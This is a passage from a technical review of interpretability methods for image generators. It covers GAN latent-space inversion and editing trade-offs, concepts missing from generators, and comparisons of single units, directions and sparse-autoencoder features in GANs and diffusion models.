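To test whether the latent codes were meaningful, Abdal and colleagues morphed one image into another by moving in a straight line between their codes. This worked for two faces but failed for two images of the same non-face kind. When the images were of different kinds, the outline of a human face appeared partway. Abdal and colleagues conjecture that the early layers still produce something like a face and the later layers overwrite it. They didn't test this by looking at the intermediate feature maps, but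 the conjecture would explain both the good reconstructions and the failed morphs.

The search in W+ can also reproduce damage. When Abdal and colleagues removed the nose from a photograph, the reconstruction had no nose either, although the generator had learned from complete faces. But shifting a photograph of a face 140 pixels to the right could prevent the search from finding a valid face, so success doesn't depend only on whether the picture shows a face.

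### One picture, two codes

Two codes can give the same picture and still respond differently to an edit. Suppose a generator has two layers, which receive the numbers $w_1$ and $w_2$, and outputs a single pixel with brightness $w_1w_2$. In training both layers always receive the same number, so ordinary codes have $w_1 = w_2$. An edit adds 1 to both numbers.

| Code | Picture | After one step | After two steps |
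|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), ordinary | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| (8, 0.5) | 4 | 13.5 | 25 |
| (4, −1) | −4 | 0 | 6 |

The first two codes give identical pictures, but the edit affects them differently. The third gives a picture that no ordinary code can, since a number times itself is never negative. In a real generator, a small step αn changes the picture by about αJn, where J is the generator's Jacobian at the starting code. Choosing a code to match a photograph determines the picture at that code, but not J. Methods such as InterFaceGAN learn n from ordinary codes, so there is little reason to expect n to have the same effect far from those codes.

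Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) show this in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* with a StyleGAN2 for cars. They generated a car from an ordinary code, then inverted the picture into W+ to get a second code for nearly the same picture. The same edits produced realistic cars from the original code and warped cars from the second. The generator had made the original picture, so the warping can't be the result of starting from a real photograph.

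### Reconstruction against editing

Wu and colleagues inverted photographs into W, W+ and S separately. Reconstruction was most accurate in S, followed by W+ and then W, while edits looked most natural in W, followed by W+ and then S. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, with no numerical score.

The spaces rank in this order for reconstruction because every code in W is also available in W+, by repeating it 18 times, and every code in W+ gives a point in S. The best possible reconstruction therefore never gets worse from W to W+ to S. S is more flexible than W+ even though W+ has slightly more coordinates. Several layers convert one w of 512 numbers into 1024 style parameters, all of which can vary freely in S. In the last layer, 512 numbers control only 64 style parameters. Across all layers, codes in W+ can reach at most 7040 of the 9088 dimensions of S.

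Tov and colleagues measured the trade-off within W+ by comparing two encoders. They trained one mainly to reconstruct photographs. For the other, they added a small discriminator that learns to tell the encoder's codes from the mapping network's, and they penalized differences between the 18 codes. Both changes keep its codes close to W. In a survey, 87 people chose the more realistic of two edited pictures, one from each encoder.

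| | Reconstruction only | Kept close to W |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among the 18 codes, faces | 324.8 | 20.2 |
| Reconstruction error (LPIPS), faces | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Reconstruction error (LPIPS), cars | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Reconstruction error (LPIPS), horses | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Edited picture preferred, faces | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| Edited picture preferred, cars | 18.3% | 81.7% |
| Edited picture preferred, horses | 13.5% | 86.5% |

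Moving gradually from the first encoder's code to the second's made reconstructions worse and edits better, so the trade-off is continuous. However, the first encoder's edited faces had the better (lower) FID, 62.5 against 81.1 for the second's. Tov and colleagues argue that FID also penalises differences from the original photographs that do not make a picture less realistic.

Survey participants judged only realism, so their answers don't show whether the edits had the intended effect. A test by Tov and colleagues comes closer to measuring that. They edited a code, generated the picture, encoded it again and reversed the edit, then measured how far the result was from the original code. For faces, the average distance was 54.7 for the first encoder and 22.3 for the second. The first encoder's codes vary more to begin with, which may explain part of this gap.

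Hybrid methods are a common compromise. Wu and colleagues trained an encoder for S and then ran 50 optimisation steps instead of a few thousand. In their examples, this gave good reconstructions and edits without visible artefacts. *Localized Latent Editing for Dose-Response Modeling in Botulinum Toxin Injection Planning* (2026) uses a similar method for patients with very asymmetric faces, who look unlike the mostly healthy people in the encoder's training data. It adds 30 optimisation steps in W+, gives extra weight to the eyes and mouth, and keeps the latent code near the average.

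Photographs are hard to invert into Z or W, so W+ remains a standard choice, as in *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model* (2026). Some newer encoders also output feature maps for the generator. *MambaStyle* (2025) reports that this improves the trade-off but usually requires larger networks, and proposes a smaller, faster encoder. Another method, PTI, described in the survey *Image Inversion* (2025), finds a code and then fine-tunes the generator to fit the photograph. This is useful for editing, but because fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, the reconstruction is weaker evidence about the original generator.

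Diffusion models have a similar trade-off. Inverting one means running its denoising steps backwards, from a photograph to noise, and the calculation is unstable near the photograph. *SSI-DM* (2026) skips the unstable part by adding some noise at the start. Too little noise leaves visible artefacts, but more noise lets the reconstruction drift further from the photograph, so the method uses an intermediate amount.

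### Why a direction may be missing

A faithful reconstruction doesn't show that a generator represents what is in the photograph. The face generator could reproduce a car, but that is no reason to expect a direction for wheels in its latent space. It would be better evidence if the photograph's latent code were close to those of ordinary generated images, and if known edits to that code had their usual effects.

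When a search finds no direction for an attribute, there are at least three possible explanations. The attribute may be missing from the training data, the generator may not have learned it, or the search may have missed it. SeFa found no suitable direction for glasses in a Progressive GAN trained on faces, but InterFaceGAN found one in the same kind of generator, so SeFa's search probably missed it.

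Comparing generators trained on the same photographs helps separate the first two explanations. The three bedroom generators had the same training data but very different FSDs, so the data can't account for all their omissions. Rarity doesn't fully explain them either. In the church photographs, people are more common than fountains, yet the generator underrepresented people, and Bau and colleagues leave the reason open.

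Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, made a similar comparison for four diffusion models that generate images from text. They took 10,000 captioned photographs from LAION-5B, the collection used to train all four, and had each model generate an image from every caption. Instead of a list of object classes, they used 32,000 visual concepts learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an image's features as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If $\xi_k$ is the strength of concept k in an image, its score is

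$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\xi_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\xi_k]\big)$$

where σ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the concept is equally strong in both sets, and Bohacek and colleagues count it as suppressed below 0.1.

All four models suppressed some concepts, including bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. The scores of two versions of Stable Diffusion correlated at 0.82, but the older version's scores correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Only Kandinsky failed to draw a pan mentioned in the caption. Gaps that all the models share may come from the data, but a gap in only one model must have some other cause. Concepts that were rare in the photographs tended to have larger errors, though 10,000 images may be too few to measure the rarest ones.

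Even with the larger vocabulary, the method still depends on a judge, and it misses any concept that the autoencoder and the network beneath it represent poorly. In the generators trained on chest scans, none of the named directions concerned disease, and finding out why would require a judge that recognises small growths. If the judge found growths in the shrunken training slices but not in the generated ones, the generator would be failing to produce them. If it found them in both, the next step would be to search for the direction again.

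## Single units, directions or sparse features

Bohacek and colleagues found gaps in diffusion models using 32,000 concepts, each an entry in a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder had learned. Researchers can also build such a dictionary for a hidden layer, which gives them three candidates for the part of a network to name: a single unit, a direction that combines many units, or a dictionary entry, usually called a sparse feature.

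At each location, a layer with 512 units produces 512 activations, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of this space, so it is a direction with all its weight on one channel. Units deserve special attention only if the network treats these axes differently from other directions.

### The case for single units

Most networks treat single channels differently from other directions, because they apply a nonlinear function to each channel separately. Suppose two channels have the values (1, −1) and the function sets negative values to zero. The result is (1, 0). On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same point has the coordinates (1.41, 0). The function leaves these unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). StyleGAN's style parameters also act on one channel at a time.

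These operations make the channel axes special, but they don't guarantee that training puts anything nameable on them. Earlier work on classifiers had even found random mixtures of units to be as interpretable as the units themselves. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained to recognise scenes. They drew a random rotation Q, applied it to the layer's activations f(x), and dissected the 256 rotated channels as if they were units. If g is the rest of the network, then

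$$g'(r) = g(Q^T r) \qquad \text{gives} \qquad g'(Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

so the rotated network makes exactly the same predictions. If nameable directions were equally common everywhere, the rotated channels would match as many different concepts as the original units. They matched 80% fewer. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the size of the rotation.

A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. Both networks matched fewer concepts after rotation. The researchers also froze the convolutional layers and retrained the later ones, which raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. The later layers could therefore use the rotated activations almost as well, even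 though far fewer of the rotated channels had a recognisable meaning.

The test shows that units are better than typical directions, but not that they are the best directions. A random direction in 256 dimensions gives each unit a weight of about 1/16, so it mixes nearly every unit in the layer. A direction that combined three window units might match windows better than any of the three, but a random rotation would almost never produce it.

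The advantage of units also depends on training. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but clearly reduced the number of interpretable units. The longer paper suggests that evening out the channels' scales lets training rotate the axes more freely. The drop may not carry over to GANs, since a different kind of normalisation increased the number of labelled units in the bedroom generators.

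### Why one unit may not be enough

An object usually depends on a set of units, even when a single unit matches it, so *GAN Dissection* intervened on 20 units at a time. DatasetGAN (2021) uses all of StyleGAN's channels together. It learns from a handful of generated images whose parts people have labeled, and can then label detailed parts in new ones.

DatasetGAN shows that the channels jointly contain this information and that a few examples are enough to learn to extract it. It doesn't show how the information is distributed among the channels, because a labelling network that begins with weighted sums of all the channels can adjust its weights to compensate for any rotation of them, as AlexNet's later layers did.

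*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) likewise reads named concepts from StyleGAN's latent codes to build a classifier that bases its decisions on those concepts. The paper argues that a generator's codes preserve rare details a classifier's features often omit. This can only be true of details the generator learned to generate, and the church and bedroom generators left out some objects entirely.

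A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The living-room unit that responded most strongly to sofas but more often to ceilings may be another. Whether two things are unrelated depends partly on the words available to describe them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* lists a unit that responds to white ellipsoids and jets, and "smooth, pale, rounded shape" might describe both.

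The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so they overlap, and one unit contributes to many features. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) warn that this can undermine explanations of single units.

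Units can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that features can be perpendicular to each other without lining up with individual units. If trees lie along (1, 1) and windows along (1, −1), both units respond to both objects, even though two dimensions are enough for two features. A rotation would then give each feature its own axis. Under superposition, no rotation can do this, because there are more features than axes.

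### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions that can be much larger than the number of units. Let r be a layer's activations at one location. The autoencoder computes a longer list a of feature strengths and rebuilds r from it:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,r + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{r} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

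ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many features.

Suppose a layer with two units represents three objects, with their directions spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for trees, (−0.5, 0.87) for windows and (−0.5, −0.87) for lamps. An autoencoder that has learned these directions can measure how far r points along each one and set negative results to zero.

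| Object at the location, each with strength 2 | Units | Features (tree, window, lamp) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Window | (−1, 1.73) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Lamp | (−1, −1.73) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Tree and window | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The first unit changes with all three objects, while each feature responds to only one. When a tree and a window occur together, the autoencoder detects both but halves their strengths. When all three objects occur together, their directions cancel, so the layer's activations are the same as at an empty location. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

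The penalty matters because many codes can give the same reconstruction. The three directions add up to zero, so (1, 3, 1) and (0, 2, 0) rebuild the activations for a window equally well. The penalty is 5λ for the first code and 2λ for the second, so training moves toward the second. The penalty also weakens real features a little. With λ = 0.2, the best strength for the window is 1.9 instead of 2. Some versions avoid this by keeping only the k strongest features and dropping the penalty.

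### Sparse generators

Few papers, if any, seem to apply sparse autoencoders to GAN generators. Two earlier designs make the generator itself sparse. *Inducing Sparse Coding and And-Or Grammar from Generator Network* (2019) keeps only the K largest activations in each layer's feature maps and sets the rest to zero. *Inducing Hierarchical Compositional Model by Sparsifying Generator Network* (2019) makes the connections between layers sparse, so one can follow how smaller parts of an image form larger ones.

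Neither design explains an existing generator, because both change what the generator computes. The first also keeps the original channels as its features, so it can't represent more features than there are channels, although it may encourage each channel to specialise.

### From one latent code to many steps

A diffusion model generates an image over many passes, so it has no single hidden vector that one pass turns into the finished image. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, which shrinks the noisy image to a small grid and then enlarges it again. The activations at the bottleneck, where the grid is smallest, form h-space.

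As He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, describe it, Kwon and colleagues (2023) edited images by adding a learned shift Δh to these activations. Each denoising step combines an estimate P of the clean image with a term D that leads back towards the noisy one. The edit changes only the estimate:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\; P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

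Here $x_t$ is the image at step t, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $\alpha_{t-1}$ comes from the noise schedule. Edits in h-space, like those in a GAN's latent space, can also change attributes they were not meant to change. When He and colleagues increased the shift for smiling, the edit also changed people's identity, hairstyle and gender.

### CASL: one feature for each attribute

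He and colleagues hoped to separate these effects with a sparse autoencoder. They treated the 512 bottleneck activations at each location as one vector and trained a dictionary of 65,536 features, without labels, on images at 50 noise levels. For each attribute, they then trained a linear map $W_\Delta$ that turns feature strengths into a shift of the activations. This training used 1,000 photographs and a loss that compares the edited image with a text description through CLIP. They took the features with the largest weights in the map as the attribute's features.

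To test each attribute, they edited 32 faces using only the attribute's top feature. Their metric, the editing precision ratio, is the average change in a classifier's score for the target attribute divided by the average change for other attributes. They also tested how well an attribute's top features predict whether a face has that attribute.

| Attribute | Precision ratio, CASL | Best other method | Accuracy from 1 feature | From 16 features |
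|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 | 67.1% | 99.3% |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 | 67.5% | 81.8% |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 65.5% | 85.5% |
| Beard | 2.16 | 2.06 | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.30 | 67.7% | 93.8% |

CASL has the highest ratio for all five attributes, but only its lead for smiling is large. The reported spreads around CASL's averages range from 0.6 to 2.3, so chance could explain the other four leads. The ratio for the nose edit is near 1, so the edit changed the score for big noses hardly more than the average unrelated score. That comparison is rough because the ratio, unlike Wu and colleagues' attribute dependency, doesn't adjust for how much each classifier's score normally varies.

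The accuracies don't support a simple match between features and attributes either. One feature alone is a weak sign of a smile, since guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the information is spread over several features. He et al. write that 16 features give more than 93% accuracy for every attribute, but their table lists 81.8% for big noses and 85.5% for youth. Editing several features at once also made the edits less precise. So an attribute seems to need several features, some of which also affect other things.

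A successful CASL edit doesn't show that the sparse feature itself produces smiles. CASL adds a column of $W_\Delta$, not the feature's own direction in the autoencoder. Training adjusted that column to produce the attribute, and the feature only determines how strongly to add it. One control would be to train the same map on randomly chosen features and see how well it works, much as Wang and Veitch trained edits for random attention heads.

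### Features that follow a picture over time

CASL uses one dictionary at many noise levels, but it doesn't learn how a feature develops from one step to the next. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on the whole sequence of steps. They recorded a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points as it generated each of 50,000 images.

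Neighbouring steps are very similar, so a dictionary trained on the raw sequence would mostly describe what carries over. Yeung and colleagues therefore predict each step from the one before and keep what the prediction misses:

$$e_i = r_i - (W_i\,r_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the normalised activation vector at step $i$. If a tiger's stripes first appear at step 2 and then persist predictably, they affect $r_2$ and every later activation vector, but only one residual, $e_2$. The autoencoder receives the first activation vector and the five residuals together, so each of its 3,840 features spans the full sequence.

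With this method, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between steps, compared with 4% for a dictionary trained on raw sequences. Part of this gap comes from measuring effects in the same residuals the method was trained on. When Yeung and colleagues measured plain differences between steps instead, the gap narrowed to 59% versus 37%.

The researchers tested the features without labelling them, by using them to infer when a prompt had changed. For 290 pairs of prompts, such as "cat" and "tiger", they switched from the first prompt to the second at one of four steps. They then took the five features whose strengths changed most and inferred the time of the switch from when those features normally act. This was right in 60% of cases, while the raw dictionary was right in 25%, the same as guessing. When the second prompt was present from the start,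 the method correctly chose the first transition for 260 of 290 images.

This test is unusually clean because it needs no judge network to name anything, but it shows little about what the features mean. Yeung and colleagues note that five features don't reveal the kind of edit made, and they leave the features' meaning and causal role open. They also trained only one model of each type. The dictionary explained 47% of the variance in the raw activations and 31% in the residuals, so it leaves out much of what the layer computes.

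### ELROND: principal components against sparse features

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) study how a text-to-image model's images can vary for a single prompt, such as "A picture of a cat". They compare PCA, the method behind GANSpace, with a sparse autoencoder on the same data from the model.

Their data are gradients rather than activations. They generate 10,000 images from the prompt and repeatedly pick two, i and j. They add noise to image i, and the model guesses the clean image from the noisy version $\tilde{x}_i$ and the vector e that represents the word "cat". The gradient

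$$g_{ij} = \nabla_e \,\lVert f(e, \tilde{x}_i) - x_j \rVert^2$$

shows how a small change in e would affect the distance between the guess f and image j. After collecting 10,000 gradients, they extract directions with PCA or train an autoencoder that describes each gradient with 32 of 2,048 features. Adding a direction to e then changes the cats. Over five concepts, PCA gave 65 to 95 usable directions, and the autoencoder used between 1,425 and 1,880 features.

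Skierś and colleagues first tested the gradients on a small model that draws coloured shapes, where they knew which properties could vary. The recovered space covered 94% to 97% of the true one. This result supports using the gradients, but it can't show whether PCA or sparse features are better, because rotating the axes inside a space doesn't change the space.

Skierś and colleagues made the direct comparison using SDXL-DMD, a fast version of the text-to-image model SDXL that produces less varied images than the original. They added random combinations of three directions and computed the FID between the resulting images and images from SDXL.

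| Concept | No directions added | PCA | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 37.55 | 26.57 | 26.35 |
| Cat | 38.79 | 23.60 | 19.94 |
| Dog | 50.25 | 32.95 | 25.13 |
| Monster | 103.95 | 107.46 | 99.63 |
| Person | 86.94 | 47.35 | 38.90 |

Sparse features did better for every concept, but only barely for cars. Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, then rated 300 pairs of images for each method on a scale from 1 to 5. The change in the intended concept scored almost the same for both methods, 4.79 for sparse features and 4.76 for PCA. Unwanted changes were smaller with sparse features. For example, changes to the background scored 1.61, compared with 1.87 for PCA.

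Skierś and colleagues attribute the better FID to the autoencoder placing more features where variations are common. That would make sparse features a better sample of what the model can generate, but not necessarily easier to name. The FID test combined three directions at random, so it couldn't show whether each direction had a distinct meaning. Some directions from either method had no visible effect or produced only strange textures. In prompts with several objects, strong edits to one object sometimes changed another.

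### Pitch, loudness and timbre

Labels for sound can be more objective because its properties can be measured. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2025), Paek, Zang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the codes of three audio compression models. They then used linear classifiers to predict measured properties of the sound from the sparse features. Accuracy was 75% to 87% for pitch (66 classes). For loudness (20 classes), it was 56% to 63% in one model and 17% to 49% in the other two. For timbre (20 classes), it was 17% to 46%.

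In the published example, a recording of chords, adding a classifier's weights to the features changed the chosen property and largely preserved the others. Paek and colleagues don't report how often such edits succeed. They also don't report how accurately the same properties can be predicted from the original codes, so the accuracies can't show that sparse features are better than ordinary directions. When they followed a music generator through its 32 steps, pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre and then loudness.

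### Doubts about sparse features

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts can learn different features. If a feature appears in only one of them, it is hard to argue that the feature is a natural part of the network. In ELROND, Skierś and colleagues tested stability only for PCA, not for sparse features. The PCA spaces from two independent sets of images overlapped by 93%.

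The number of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. The same 50,000 gradients for "monster" used 1,497 entries in a dictionary of 2,048 and 9,228 entries in one of 65,536. The larger dictionary may divide a broad feature into narrower ones. Neither number measures how many kinds of monster the model distinguishes.

The sparsity penalty can also merge attributes that usually occur together. Suppose age and glasses have perpendicular directions and both are present with strength 1. Two separate features add 2λ to the loss, but a single feature along the diagonal has strength 1.41 and adds only 1.41λ. If older people in the images nearly always wear glasses, the penalty favors learning "old with glasses" as one feature. Sparse features can therefore reproduce the correlations that made InterFaceGAN's age direction add glasses.

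A sparse autoencoder can get good summary scores even when the network it describes has random weights, so good scores don't show that the network learned the features. This may be because the input data already contain sparse structure, which a random network passes on. A GAN with random weights would be a cleaner control, since its input is only random numbers.

Features that matter for reconstruction may also matter little to the network's task. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the activations of a CLIP image encoder with an autoencoder's reconstruction. Accuracy on one set of photographs fell from 56.6% to 36.3%. The reconstruction had lost details that CLIP needs to tell the classes apart. The comparable test in a generator would be to pass reconstructed activations to the later layers and look for missing objects.

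Naming still depends on the judgment of a person or another model. CASL uses CLIP to connect features with words, and ELROND uses Qwen2-VL to assess what changed. A dictionary of 65,536 features also has far more to name than a layer of 512 units, so people can check only a small share by hand.

Research on language models gives some support to the case for single units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the units inside a model's MLPs form as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder learns. These units also come after a function that acts on each one separately, but it isn't clear that the result would hold for images.

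The church generator would be a good test case for comparing these options. One could switch off the best tree unit, the best 20 tree units and the best sparse feature for trees in the same layer, then measure how much tree area disappears each time and how much the rest of the picture changes. Repeating this with several autoencoders trained from different random starts would show whether the tree feature depends on the start.
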